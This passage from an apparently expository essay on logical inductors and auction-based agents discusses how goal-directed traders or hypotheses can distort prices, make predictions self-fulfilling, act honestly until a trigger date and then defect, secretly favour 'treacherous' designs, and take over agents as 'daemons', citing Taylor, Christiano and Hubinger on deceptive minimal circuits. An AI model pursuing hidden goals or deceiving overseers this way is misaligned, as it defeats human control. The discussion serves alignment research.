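so that the agent receives a little more for outputting 10 but far more if the market expects it to output 5. Suppose it nearly always outputs 5 and the market gives this a probability of 99 percent. Its payoff is 0.104. On the rare days when it explores, the market still expects a 5, so outputting 10 brings 0.109. The agent learns that 10 is better and switches to it. The market learns to expect 10, and the payoff falls to 0.011. Every experiment gave a correct result for that day, but none of them measured what would happen if the agent changed its habits.

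Something similar happens when two agents of equal ability play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose one agent tries to predict the other's move and copy it. The other agent's experimental betrayals are random, so they don't affect the prediction, and each one is profitable. That agent learns to betray, the copying agent learns to expect this, and the cooperation ends.

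*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* prefers an agent that experiments only when it expects the information to be worth it. The post leaves the theory of such an agent open, including a hoped-for proof that the agent will explore enough unless it believes that some actions are traps, meaning that they do lasting damage. Such an agent would avoid the destructive button, but a rich trader could easily prevent the experiment by using conditional contracts to make an action look catastrophic instead of merely poor. Judging by the prices, the agent would then have a good reason never to try the action, and the market would keep cancelling the trader's bets. Another possible remedy is to hold auctions in which traders pay to have an untried option tested.

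### Sentences that never settle

A sentence with neither a proof nor a disproof never pays out, so a trader that distorts its price never takes a final loss. The sentence's eventual price is at least C · 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars and at most one dollar minus that amount, where C is a constant and κ(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence φ. Each extra bit halves the distance between these limits and zero or one dollar. If C were one thousandth and the program had 20 bits, the price could settle anywhere from about a billionth of a dollar to about a billionth of a dollar below one dollar.

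The proof of the lower limit shows why the limit is so weak. It uses a trader with one dollar that spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls to 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls to 25 cents, and so on. If the price fell all the way to zero, this trader would collect an unlimited number of shares. Each would be worth a dollar in some plausible world, because no proof ever rules out the worlds where the sentence is true, so the trader would exploit the market. But if someone holds the price at 10 cents, the trader buys three shares and stops. The criterion is satisfied, and the price can stay there forever.

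A trader must still tie up money to hold a price. Suppose a goal-directed trader has $80 of the $100 in a market, and the other traders give an undecidable sentence a probability of 50 percent. By the Kelly formula, the goal-directed trader can raise the price to 90 cents by spending all its money on about 89 shares. The trader then has nothing in worlds where the sentence is false, so Budgeter blocks any other bet that might lose money in those worlds. Because the sentence never settles, this restriction is permanent unless the trader sells its shares.

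So a limited budget restricts how many undecidable prices a trader can distort at once, but not how long a distortion lasts. The trader pays once, and its opponents have already sold as many shares as they want at 90 cents, so nothing pushes the price back down unless they become richer or new traders join them. In the algorithm, new traders keep joining, but they bring less than two dollars in total.

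The trader can also still use some of its money. Its 89 shares are worth $89 in worlds where the sentence is true, so it can trade conditional contracts that the market cancels if the sentence is false.

Moving the price back and forth would be expensive, because other traders could profit from every swing. The price has to converge, but a rich trader may be able to choose the value it converges to.

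A trader sometimes doesn't need to be rich at all. Suppose one large trader is willing to buy the sentence at prices below 40 cents, another is willing to sell it above 70 cents, and neither wants to trade in between. Any price from 40 to 70 cents then balances the market. A third trader can submit a rule to buy

0.001 · (0.65 − P)

shares. The only balanced price is now 65 cents, at which the third trader buys nothing and risks nothing. This can happen with any sentence that the other traders are too cautious to bet on, but for a sentence that will be proved or disproved, traders with good forecasts gain by betting inside the gap. For an undecidable one, nobody has to be wrong, so the gap may never close.

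The harm a trader can do by moving a price without losing money depends on what people use that price for. If a program will never crash but no proof of this exists, a trader could hold the price of "this program crashes eventually" at 80 cents forever. But "this program crashes within a billion steps" can be checked. For any series of such programs and any time limit that a computer can calculate, a logical inductor learns to give a crash within the limit a probability close to zero, long before anyone could run the programs for that long. Someone who needs the program to work for the next ten years can therefore use the price of a crash within those ten years and ignore the price of an eventual crash.

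### Sentences that settle too late

If a sentence settles long after someone has acted on its price, the trader still loses its money in the end, but it may influence many decisions before it has to pay for the first. Suppose the engineer has to decide today whether to approve a bridge, and the relevant sentence says that a very long calculation will give a safe result. A trader can bet heavily on "safe", the engineer approves the bridge, and the calculation finishes years later. In the dam example, the operator also acted before the bet settled, but that bet settled the next day, and honest traders were soon rich enough to protect the next decision.

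Until a sentence is settled, a trader's budget is the main limit on its ability to distort the price. Money at risk on one open sentence can't pay for a second false bet, so a trader that distorts a hundred open prices at once has to divide its money among them and will move each price much less. A trader that cares only about a sentence concerning a single bridge doesn't have to divide its money, and once it has moved the price, holding it there for a year need not cost more than holding it for a day.

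The delay also slows the growth of honest traders. Suppose the sentence traded on day n settles on day 2ⁿ, and an honest trader puts all its money into one sentence at a time, always at a price of 50 cents, so each win doubles its money. Its bets on days 1, 2, 4 and 16 settle on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and its next bet won't settle until day 2^65,536. On day one million, the trader has won four times and has 16 times its original money. If every bet settled overnight, its money would grow about a millionfold in 20 days. Spreading its money over several open sentences wouldn't help much, since only 19 of the first million sentences have settled by day one million.

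Logical inductors eventually learn to price such sentences correctly, however long the delays are. In this example, though, that could take more days than anyone will ever see, and the market may misprice about a million sentences in the first million days.

The theory's results on accuracy also depend on how quickly the answers arrive. Suppose every sentence in a sequence can be decided. If a fast program can work out each answer before the market has to price the next sentence, the average error of the prices goes to zero, so the prices aren't too high or too low overall. Without this feedback, the theory guarantees only that the average error repeatedly comes back close to zero, and it may be large for long periods in between.

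Honest traders can sometimes profit without waiting for a proof. If they can tell that the rich trader will stop holding a sentence's price down next month, they can buy the sentence now and sell it after the price recovers. In a logical inductor, today's price comes to match the expected future price, so a distortion with a predictable end tends to disappear early. A goal-directed trader would therefore do best to make its plans hard to predict or hold the price until the sentence settles.

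### Prices that make themselves true

In all of these cases, the price is wrong or is never shown to be right. A trader can also change the outcome that the price predicts. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, gives the example of the Federal Reserve forecasting a recession. Companies that believe the forecast build fewer factories, which makes a recession more likely, even if there would have been none otherwise. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that public prediction markets can also affect outcomes, because voters, donors, journalists and institutions adjust their behaviour to the price. This may make the prediction come true or prevent it from doing so. Nechepurenko therefore asks whether accuracy is the right standard for judging such a market.

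Suppose a market prices the sentence "this bank will fail within a month". If the price is at least 50 cents, many customers withdraw their money, and the bank fails with 80 percent probability. If the price is lower, they leave their money in the bank, and the probability of failure is 20 percent. Prices of 80 cents and 20 cents would then both be accurate.

A trader with half of the wealth can choose between them. Say the market contains $100, the trader has $50, and the others bet as if the chance of failure were 20 percent. If the trader bets as if it were 80 percent, the Kelly price is

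0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.5,

which is just enough to frighten the customers. The bank now fails with a probability of 80 percent, as the trader's bet assumed. The trader ends up with $80 if the bank fails and $20 if it survives, or $68 on average. If it had gone along with the others, it would have kept its $50. Pushing the price towards the outcome it prefers has earned it an average of $18.

The trader profits because the other traders don't adjust. If they understand how the customers behave, they will also bet on 80 percent once the price reaches 50 cents. The price then rises to 80 cents, everyone agrees with it, and nobody makes money at anyone else's expense. The trader has still chosen the outcome without losing money.

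With less than half of the wealth, the trader has to exaggerate to bring the price to 50 cents. If it bets as if failure were certain, it needs 37.5 percent of the wealth, provided the others keep putting the chance of failure at 20 percent. But it loses everything if the bank survives, which happens one time in five. Even the trader with $50 is left with $20 if the bank survives. It can then push the next such price no higher than 36 cents against opponents that don't adjust, and it loses its influence over this kind of event.

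The limit on the market's total log loss gives no protection here, because it depends on honest traders profiting from inaccurate prices. When the price is 80 cents and the bank fails four times out of five, the price is accurate, so an honest trader cannot profit by correcting it. An honest trader that expected the price to be high would make the same bets as the goal-directed one. The two differ only in their reasons for betting on 80 percent rather than 20, which cannot be inferred from the prices or payouts.

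The reverse case is much harder to manipulate. Suppose a high price leads the government to rescue the bank, so the bank has a 20 percent chance of failing if the price is at least 50 cents and an 80 percent chance if it is lower. No price is accurate, and the market settles very close to 50 cents, where traders can't tell whether the final price will be above or below 50 cents. A trader that pushes the price up buys shares for more than 50 cents that are worth 20 cents on average, and one that pushes it down sells shares for less than 50 cents that are worth 80 cents on average. Both lose at least about 30 cents a share. Levmore points out that it is often difficult to know in advance whether a prediction will bring about its own success or failure, so a trader that guesses wrong could lose a lot of money.

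### Does rewarding accuracy help?

Replacing the market with a single forecaster paid for accuracy doesn't avoid the problem if the forecasts affect events. The usual payment formula is a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, under which an honest forecast has the best expected score as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld and Treutlein (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens when it does. If several forecasts would make themselves true, some of them score better than others. Suppose an event happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces. Announcements of 50 percent and 99 percent are both accurate, but the second has a much lower expected log loss because the outcome is nearly certain. The forecaster therefore has a reason to make the world more predictable, even if it doesn't care about the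 event itself.

The payment can even favour a false forecast. Let p be the announced probability, and suppose the event really happens with probability

0.85 · p + 0.075.

The only accurate announcement is 50 percent, which has an expected log loss of 0.69. If the forecaster announces 90 percent, the true probability becomes 84 percent, so the announcement is wrong, but its expected log loss is only 0.46. A forecaster that minimises log loss will therefore prefer announcing 90 percent to announcing 50 percent.

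Traders in a Kelly market have less reason to make events more predictable. They win money only from traders that disagree with them, so they gain nothing if everyone predicts the event equally well.

Another approach is to build forecasters that ignore their own influence. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* examines several such learning methods and shows that they arrive at forecasts that come true once announced. One method makes a forecast, observes what happens, and then fits the next forecast to the result as if the first had not affected it. In the bank example, a first forecast of 40 percent leads to failures 20 percent of the time, so the forecaster moves to 20 percent and stays there. A first forecast of 60 percent leads to 80 percent in the same way. The method does not favor either outcome, but its starting point determines which one occurs. In a market, a rich trader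 might only have to control the price at the beginning to determine the outcome.

### Effects that outlast the money

*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* describes how early bets could have a permanent effect in the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each wants to go straight while the other swerves, but if both go straight, they crash. Two agents play this game every day, each guided by its own logical inductor. In the first agent's market, a trader with a very large starting budget uses conditional contracts to make swerving look bad on even-numbered days. A trader in the second agent's market does the same on odd-numbered days.

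The first agent initially goes straight on even days because of the distorted price. The second agent's market learns this pattern, so the second agent starts to swerve on those days. Going straight on even days is then the first agent's best choice, regardless of its market's earlier beliefs about swerving. The roles are reversed on odd days.

The pattern probably continues even if the two traders later run out of money. If the first agent explores by going straight on an odd day, the other agent also goes straight, so they crash and the first agent's market learns to expect a crash. Exploration removed the false price in the game with 5 and 10 because the better option was still available, but in Chicken it reinforces the pattern because the other agent has adapted to the original distortion. The post describes this result as very plausible but does not prove that logical inductors would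 behave this way.

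## Can the market learn what its traders know before they exploit it?

A goal-directed trader that starts with little money has to earn its influence by working out something that prices don't yet reflect. But the computer that runs the market also runs the traders' calculations. If the market could use the results directly, the trader would have no private knowledge to profit from.

Jessica Taylor made a similar argument about ideal agents in the post about the rocket to Neptune, dated 11 February 2017, and qualified it in a second post twelve days later. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, Taylor wrote both while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

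### The rocket model

One agent, A, wants the rocket and simulates another agent, B. Taylor wanted to know how asking B could ever work better for A than thinking about rockets directly.

Taylor's model gives each design r two scores between 0 and 1. The first, s(r), measures how well the rocket reaches Neptune. The second, t(r), measures how treacherous it is, meaning how far it secretly serves B's values. The two agents' payoffs are

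A: s(r) − 0.1 · t(r)

B: s(r) + 0.1 · t(r).

A and B both mainly want the rocket to arrive, but B would also like it to be treacherous and A would not. B has some information Z and writes a message. A has information Y, reads the message by simulating B, and then chooses a design.

B can manipulate A only if B knows something that A doesn't. If A can also see Z, it can ignore the message and pick the best design itself.

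Taylor's example of such knowledge uses a hash function, which scrambles a string of bits so thoroughly that the practical way to find an input that gives a particular kind of output is to try one input after another. A design works if its hash starts with 100 zeros and fails otherwise. A design is treacherous if its own first bit is 1. Z contains two working designs, the harmless r₀ and the treacherous r₁, and Y is empty.

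Only about one string in 2^100 works. At a billion tries a second, A would need about 40 trillion years to find one. B sends r₁, and A can check with a single calculation that it works. A can also see from the first bit that the design is treacherous, but it accepts anyway, because a payoff of 0.9 is far better than guessing, which would almost certainly fail. B gets 1.1 instead of the 1 it would have got by sending an honest message.

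This outcome assumes that both agents follow causal decision theory, which here means that A takes the best option available once the message has arrived. If B expected A to refuse every treacherous design on principle, B would send r₀, since a harmless rocket is worth 1 to B and a failed one at most 0.1. B would also send r₀ if A cared more about treachery than about reaching Neptune. If the weight on treachery were 2 instead of 0.1, for example, accepting r₁ would give A a payoff of −1, so A would refuse it. B can therefore demand no more than its knowledge is worth to A, as long as A can recognise treachery, which no single bit would reveal in a real rocket design.

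### Facts that reach the market only as trades

Taylor considers A's position strange for an ideal agent. A is running the simulation, so if B knows a working design, that design is somewhere in A's memory. In principle, A should be able to learn everything B has worked out.

Taylor points out that logical inductors have a version of A's problem, because a trader can have the result of a calculation before the market does. At first, the market can use the result only through the trader's bets, which correspond to B's message.

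Suppose a trader with 1 percent of the wealth in a Kelly market calculates that a certain digit of pi is odd, while everyone else puts the chance at 50 percent. If the trader bets everything, the price rises to only 50.5 cents. The computer has already calculated the answer, but the market's belief has hardly changed. The trader's money nearly doubles when the bet settles, and after seven such bets it has more than half of the wealth. The trader could instead have made no bet, or bet the wrong way to mislead someone, and the market would have had no record that the answer was already in memory.

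### Updating on everything the traders compute

Taylor's proposed solution is an algorithm that updates on every logical fact computed while it runs, so that no part of the system has information that the whole lacks. Taylor doesn't describe such an algorithm in detail. In one simple version, the deductive process would reveal a record of every trader's calculations, in sentences such as "this program has a 1 in its fifth memory cell after 4,000 steps". Each sentence would be true and provable, so the market could safely accept it.

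If the market learned everything its traders know as soon as they knew it, the price of "this digit is odd" would reach a dollar as soon as a trader finished calculating the digit, and the trader would earn nothing from it. This would undermine the wealth claim for traders that have to earn their money, but it wouldn't affect a trader that the designers made rich at the start. It also wouldn't stop a trader from exploiting a price that causes its own prediction to come true, because that requires no secret knowledge.

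The market needs to learn that a 1 in the fifth cell means the digit is odd, as well as having a record of the memory cells. An honest trader could teach it this by running the other trader's program for 4,000 steps, reading the cell and betting accordingly. The market already includes such copying traders, since one polynomial-time program can run another if it has a somewhat larger time limit. But a copying trader has to start with its own money, and its code has to specify which cell to read. If the original program encrypts its memory, the code for reading it could be long and slow.

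Taylor saw one main way the solution could be impossible. Simulating agents with different values might be the most efficient way to reason about some unrelated facts, and there might be no way to use those agents' thoughts directly. This would be a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent can combine any goal with any level of ability, because an agent with the wrong goal would have to rely on agents with other goals to reason efficiently.

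A reader suggested how this could happen to an agent with limited time. Suppose the agent's own method needs about 2^n steps to solve a problem of size n, but an algorithm it only partly understands gives an approximate answer in about n² steps, with a small bias in an unknown direction. At n = 100, the agent's method takes about 10^30 steps and the algorithm takes about 10,000. The agent needs the fast algorithm but might be wise to treat it as a hostile adviser with private information.

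The reply was that the agent must have some reason to believe that the fast algorithm is roughly right, and that this might let it learn what the algorithm knows. The counterargument was that this learning could take just as unreasonably long. Another comment suggested that a logical inductor could probably absorb its traders' knowledge, but only by giving up efficiency, and compared the difficulty to the suspected gap between solving a problem and checking a solution. The rocket model has this kind of gap, since A can check a design with one calculation but would need about 2^100 calculations to find one. The comments don't prove that the cure must be slow, but they raise that possibility, which the first post left out.

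### Judging traders by their record

If the market lacks the computing power to examine a trader's calculations, it can still judge the trader by its results. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use a simple example to show how little a good record can prove. They ask how many 1s someone would have to see a program print before trusting it completely, if a single 0 would be a catastrophe.

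The longest that a program of length L can run before printing a 0 is BB(L), a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Anyone who wants to be certain about a program of length L has to watch it for at least that long. Averaging over programs helps very little, because there are only about 2^L of them. Even if every program except the slowest were easy to judge, the average wait would be roughly BB(L)/2^L, which also grows faster than any such function.

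A limit on computing time doesn't solve this either. A trader could bet honestly until day 2^(2^100) and distort prices afterward. The instruction to switch takes only a few characters to write, and the trader can check the date quickly by counting the digits of the day number.

A logical inductor doesn't need to trust its traders completely, because it limits what each can win or lose. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent with intelligent parts shouldn't rely on outsmarting them without a strong reason to think it always can. In the market, relying on outsmarting the traders would mean counting on honest ones to have enough money and knowledge to correct the others whenever an important decision comes up.

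### Defence at every level

In the second post, Taylor concluded that the first argument probably holds in some cases but not in general. An agent that makes the best possible use of its computing power will probably contain daemons and will spend some resources on an "immune system" against them.

Taylor pictures the agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top, subagents pursuing parts of that goal below it, and further subagents below those. A goal can become corrupted at any level. A market can have levels too, because a trader may run its own smaller market to make forecasts. A program in that smaller market may have goals that conflict with the trader's.

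Arbital's *Optimization daemons* lists four conditions, any one of which would be enough to prevent daemons:

- The optimisation is too weak to produce them.
- The space of possible solutions is too restricted to contain them.
- The system understands the problem well enough to avoid creating them.
- Every subagent that the system creates shares its goals and safety properties.

A logical inductor that runs for long enough meets none of these conditions. Its traders include every fast program, and it rewards successful bets regardless of their purpose.

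Taylor uses an analogy with cancer in whales to suggest that an agent can defend itself effectively against daemons and still be efficient, but calls the argument informal. Cancer can take over a whale, but the whale then can't gather food, and the cancer would need defences against further cancers of its own. Any animal able to live as a whale does needs similar defences, so cancer doesn't put whales at a special disadvantage. Similarly, daemons that take over an agent need defences against their own daemons. Unless the takeovers go on forever, they end with an agent whose defences work.

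The reassurance is weaker for an agent that cares only about an abstract mathematical world. Suppose it runs on a computer that is vulnerable to row hammer, an attack that changes data in one part of memory by repeatedly accessing the memory next to it. The agent's idealised picture of computing includes errors in its random sampling but not row hammer, so it might guard only against the sampling errors. A daemon could then use row hammer.

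An agent might accept some inefficiency for stronger defences, but the inefficiency could grow with the agent's size. Taylor imagines a world that uses 10 percent more resources to guard against takeover by its nations, while each nation does the same against its cities, each city against its inhabitants, and so on down to the parts of cells. If these increases compound over ten levels, the total resources needed rise by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6.

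A larger system needs more levels. If every part consists of two smaller parts, a system with a million of the smallest parts has about 20 levels. If each level increases the resources needed by 10 percent, compounded, the system needs 6.7 times as many. With a billion parts, it has about 30 levels and needs 17 times as many. For n parts, the factor is roughly n^0.14, so no fixed multiple is enough for systems of every size. If each level instead adds 10 percent of the original amount, the factors are only 3 and 4, but they still grow without limit. Taylor was unsure whether real systems have this structure.

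### Daemons all the way down

Paul Christiano replied that the takeovers might never end with a well-defended agent, so that it could be "daemons all the way down". A daemon that takes over its parent would expect to lose some of its influence to daemons of its own. It might accept this because, on average, daemons like it gain as much from taking over others as they lose. A daemon could cheat by defending itself while still attacking its parent, but if the competition were fierce enough, the resources it spent on defence would put it at a disadvantage.

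Christiano thought the orthogonality thesis would then probably be false, provided that defence at every level takes more resources as a system becomes more complex. The most efficient agents would end up serving a compromise among the goals that efficient daemons tend to have, whatever goals the agents' designers had given them. People could try to wait to build such an agent until they had confirmed that the daemons would give them enough in return, but Christiano doubted that people would work out such a trade.

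Christiano had long been sceptical of the thesis. In a comment on an Arbital poll about it, Christiano (2015) was surprised that so many people were 99 percent confident. The thesis could mean only that an agent with any goal is possible given unlimited computing power, or it could mean that such an agent can be as efficient as any other. Christiano considered the second reading more useful, but thought 99 percent was too high for either, especially the second.

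In Christiano's rough model of how much an efficiency loss matters, two projects compete, and the productivity of each typically varies randomly by a factor of two. A project with a 5 percent efficiency disadvantage still has about a 48 percent chance of being more productive. By the same calculation, the 6.7-fold overhead of defending a million parts would reduce this chance to less than 3 percent. In his reply to Taylor, Christiano assumed the slower, logarithmic growth and doubted that it would make the problem unrecoverable in practice. But any growing overhead would rule out a proof that a defended system can match the efficiency of an undefended one at every size.

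Another reader thought that a well-built mind probably wouldn't develop sophisticated daemons at all, since the parts of the human brain that process vision don't seem to attempt a takeover. The example shows that powerful systems can have parts that don't try to take over, but it doesn't show whether a market that deliberately includes every fast program would avoid daemons.

Taylor later used logical induction to argue that goals and ability are harder to separate than the orthogonality thesis suggests. The prices of undecidable sentences can settle at different values in different logical inductors, so they resemble goals. But they also tend to change to fit better with other prices, as beliefs do. On this view, an agent's goals change as it thinks more, even if no daemon takes over, but different agents can still end up with different goals.

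### Is the smallest circuit free of daemons?

Extracting a daemon's knowledge may be impractical even if a simpler program with the same knowledge exists. Christiano's *Open question* addresses whether such a program always exists by asking whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A circuit is a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates, and the smallest has the fewest gates.

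Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit for a task can't contain a daemon. Suppose a daemon predicts someone's behaviour well because accurate predictions keep it in use. Some of its gates work out whether it should go on predicting well, and during testing the answer is always yes. Replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" would give a smaller circuit that makes the same predictions in testing and can never decide to stop. Christiano linked this to Taylor's first argument, because the daemon's circuit already includes the part that does the useful work, and a smaller circuit could do that work alone.

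The intuition is hard to prove, partly because nobody has precisely defined a daemon. A daemon could also mix its planning and its predictions so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could separate them. This rules out a proof that gives an efficient recipe for shrinking any daemon. One reader pointed out that the recipe needn't be efficient, because the question is only whether a smaller circuit exists.

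Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, suggested a kind of daemon that the argument doesn't cover. Humans didn't have enough computing power to plan every action around leaving more descendants, so they evolved simpler goals, such as eating tasty food and making friends. The smallest circuit that reproduces as successfully as humans might also have simpler goals. It would then pursue them even in environments where they no longer helped it reproduce.

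Christiano agreed, and limited the argument to daemons that perform well as a means to something else. A trader that predicts accurately to save money for distorting the market later is one example. He thought daemons with goals like human appetites were more likely to arise but easier to deal with, because tests in a wider range of situations could reveal them. A daemon that performs well only as a means to something else would look for the first chance to misbehave that the tests had missed.

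Some problems also require a circuit to contain an agent. One reader described a circuit that takes any program as input and lists the program's first steps. If the program is a scheming agent, even the smallest such circuit must carry out the agent's reasoning. Christiano expected that any theorem would have to exclude problems like this, but a market can't easily exclude them if it prices sentences about what other agents will do.

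Evan Hubinger gave a more general argument against the intuition in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Suppose a circuit has to solve many tasks of the form "classify this image using these training examples". A table of stored answers needs more gates for every new task, so once there are enough tasks, the smallest circuit probably contains a learning method instead. Given a task, it searches for a model that does well on the examples and then runs that model. The model it finds needn't be as small as possible, even though the whole circuit is. If the search that needs the fewest gates finds a deceptive model for even one task, the smallest circuit behaves deceptively on that task.

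A commenter objected that people use machine learning when they don't know good rules for a task, whereas the smallest circuit could have those rules built in. Hubinger replied that for finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, it seems hard to do better than repeatedly stepping downhill. This makes it plausible that some of the smallest circuits search for their answers. Hubinger's argument also depends on the search finding a deceptive model, which the example doesn't show. Christiano still found it a reasonably convincing argument that the smallest circuits can be deceptive.

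Christiano also suggested a possible fix, but was unsure whether it would work. If the people judging the circuit's answers understood why small circuits were safer, they could favour answers that came from a search for small circuits. The same precaution would then apply inside the circuit.

### A market that keeps every program

Even if the smallest circuit were always free of daemons, a logical inductor wouldn't be protected, because its market keeps both the goal-directed trader and the smaller, honest version rather than discarding the larger one. If the two make the same forecasts and follow the Kelly rule, the ratio of their wealth never changes, so the honest trader benefits from its smaller size only if it starts with more money.

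Suppose starting wealth halves with each extra bit of length, and the honest version is ten bits shorter. The honest trader then starts with 1,024 times as much money as the goal-directed one. If the two eventually hold all the wealth, the goal-directed trader can move a price by about a tenth of a cent. If the honest version is one bit shorter, the goal-directed trader has a third of the wealth and can move a price by 33 cents.

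A trader with fewer gates may have longer code. The number of gates reflects how much computing a task takes, while a list that favours short programs does so even if they take a long time to run. An honest program might need much less computing but more code than a short program that simulates a world of agents. It would then start with less money. Christiano expects a preference for simplicity to produce daemons in the limit. He originally thought a preference for speed alone looked safer, but Hubinger's argument casts doubt on that too.

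Speed gives an honest trader one advantage, the chance to bet first. Suppose a forecast takes a trillion steps, and two traders can each run for n³ steps on day n. An honest trader that spends all its time on the forecast finishes it on day 10,000. A goal-directed trader that spends a tenth of its time on planning finishes about 358 days later. If the honest trader has most of the wealth, the price is already close to the truth by then, so little profit remains. But if the honest trader has only 1 percent of the wealth and everyone else is betting at 50 percent, it raises the price by half a cent, and the goal-directed trader can still make almost the whole profit when it finishes nearly a year later.

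## What changes when traders also choose actions or rewards?

In a logical inductor, a program can use its wealth to move prices, but a price affects the world only if someone acts on it. In some models of agents, programs instead bid for the right to choose the agent's next action, and in one sketch they also vote on what the agent should value. A rich program can then control the agent's behaviour directly.

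### An auction for every decision

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a sequence of decisions. Each time, it picks one of a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define rewards for the options the agent didn't take.

The agent gets advice from programs, which Oesterheld and colleagues call hypotheses. For each decision, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent then chooses an option and announces its own estimate of the reward. It must meet two conditions to count as a boundedly rational inductive agent.

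One is that its estimates can't be higher than its rewards on average in the long run. The other concerns any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often. The agent may keep rejecting such a hypothesis only if it has tested it by following its recommendations. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over the test days, of

reward received − reward promised,

and this sum has to fall without limit over the days when the agent rejects the hypothesis.

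An auction can meet both conditions. Each hypothesis has an account, and a reward of 1 counts as a dollar. A hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the reward. The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. A hypothesis that bids 90 cents for an action that yields 60 loses 30 cents, so one that often breaks its promises soon can't afford to bid what it promises.

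All accounts start empty and receive a daily allowance. In one version, the i-th hypothesis on the list gets 1/(n · i²) dollars on day n, starting on day i + 1. Over time, each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount, so it can always recover from its losses and bid again. But the total paid out per day shrinks towards zero. The agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by no more than the total allowances, so the average excess also shrinks towards zero.

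The promises are necessary because a better policy can have a lower average reward. Suppose the options are amounts of money. One policy always takes the largest amount. Another takes the smallest amount above 50 cents, or the largest amount if none is above 50 cents. If the agent tries the better policy mainly when all the amounts are small, that policy will have the lower average. Comparing each reward with a promise made for the same decision removes this bias.

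### What the auction guarantees

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a fast program can always identify an option whose reward is at least some amount, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least the average of those amounts. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises that amount. The reward is never lower than promised, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimates are at least as high as the promises, and its average reward can't be lower than its average estimate.

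A similar result covers options whose payoffs look random to any fast program. For example, if one option pays a dollar when a distant binary digit of pi is 1 and another always pays 60 cents, the agent learns to take the 60 cents nearly every time.

The auction also changes the problem of the agent that outputs 5 or 10 and is paid 50 cents or a dollar. With conditional contracts, a rich trader could make 10 look worthless at no cost, because the market cancelled its bets when the agent output 5. In the auction, nobody can bet against an option. To make the agent output 5, a rich hypothesis has to match or beat the bid of the one that correctly promises a dollar for 10. If it bids a dollar and wins the tie, it gets back only 50 cents, so with $100 it can do this about 200 times.

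The honest hypothesis still needs money to make its bid. Suppose it is tenth on the list and other hypotheses bid 50 cents for outputting 5. With the allowance above, the honest hypothesis needs about 5 · 10^22 days to save 50 cents. With an allowance of 1/(√n · i²) dollars, it needs about 800 days. But the larger allowance lets unreliable hypotheses make more bids, so it raises the limit on the agent's average overestimate after 800 days from 1.2 cents per decision to about 11 cents.

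Testing optimistic hypotheses is no safer than epsilon exploration. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a one-dollar reward for pressing a button that destroys the world, and the agent expects less from its other options, that hypothesis will eventually win the auction and the agent will press the button.

Experiments may also give misleading results in Garrabrant's modified game, where the agent earns far more if others expect it to output 5. If the expectation always matches that day's output, a hypothesis can promise a reward of 0.105 for outputting 5 and always be right, so the agent learns to output 5. If others instead base their expectation on the agent's habits, the guarantee no longer ensures that payoff.

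### Can a reliable hypothesis have other goals?

A hypothesis can keep every promise and still pursue its own goal, because the auction measures only reward. Suppose two rocket designs each bring a reward of 80 cents, but one also secretly serves a hypothesis's own goal. If the hypothesis bids 80 cents for that design and wins the tie against an honest rival, it gets its 80 cents back and has controlled the design for free. If its preferred design brings only 79 cents, it loses a little over a cent each time it outbids the rival, so $10 pays for almost a thousand decisions.

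A hypothesis can also use private knowledge to pay for worse choices. Suppose it can find an option worth 90 cents when no other hypothesis can find one worth more than 60. It bids 61 cents and makes 29 cents each time. After two such decisions, it can bid 61 cents again and choose an option worth only 10, losing 51 cents. It is still 7 cents ahead, and the agent's average reward is about 63 cents, more than the other hypotheses could have provided.

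This can't go on forever at the same rate. If a fast hypothesis can find the option worth 90 cents, the list also contains one that recommends the same option and accurately predicts its 90-cent reward. The guarantee then requires the agent's average reward to reach at least 90 cents in the long run.

However, the agent's long-run average can stay high despite rare bad decisions, and a hypothesis can use its allowance to pay for them. With the slower allowance, the second hypothesis on the list receives about 90 cents each time the number of days grows 37-fold. It can save this money, outbid an honest promise of 90 cents, and choose an option worth nothing. It can repeat this forever, at longer and longer intervals, without lowering the average. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm permanently removes a trader whose orders lose too much. Here, a ruined hypothesis always gets another chance,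 because the agent must be able to test hypotheses that were merely unlucky or short of money.

Wealth also gives traders a different kind of influence when they bid for actions. In the Kelly market, a trader with 1 percent of the wealth can move a price by at most a cent. In the auction, no hypothesis can promise more than a dollar, so one with a single dollar can bid as much as one with a million, and the winner controls the whole action. A richer hypothesis can win more often, but a single win is enough if one decision matters far more than the rest. If the dam operator's decision counts as one ordinary reward between 0 and 1, a hypothesis can buy control of the gates for at most a dollar, however many people live downstream.

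The rationality criterion also allows very different behaviour when agents interact. In the game of Chicken, for example, the two drivers might go straight equally often, or one might go straight on nine days out of ten while the other swerves. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents meeting the criterion can settle arbitrarily close to either pattern, since each driver does better in both than they could guarantee on their own. A hypothesis that prefers one pattern could try to influence early on which one emerges, and the agents would still meet the criterion.

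### Plans that take several days

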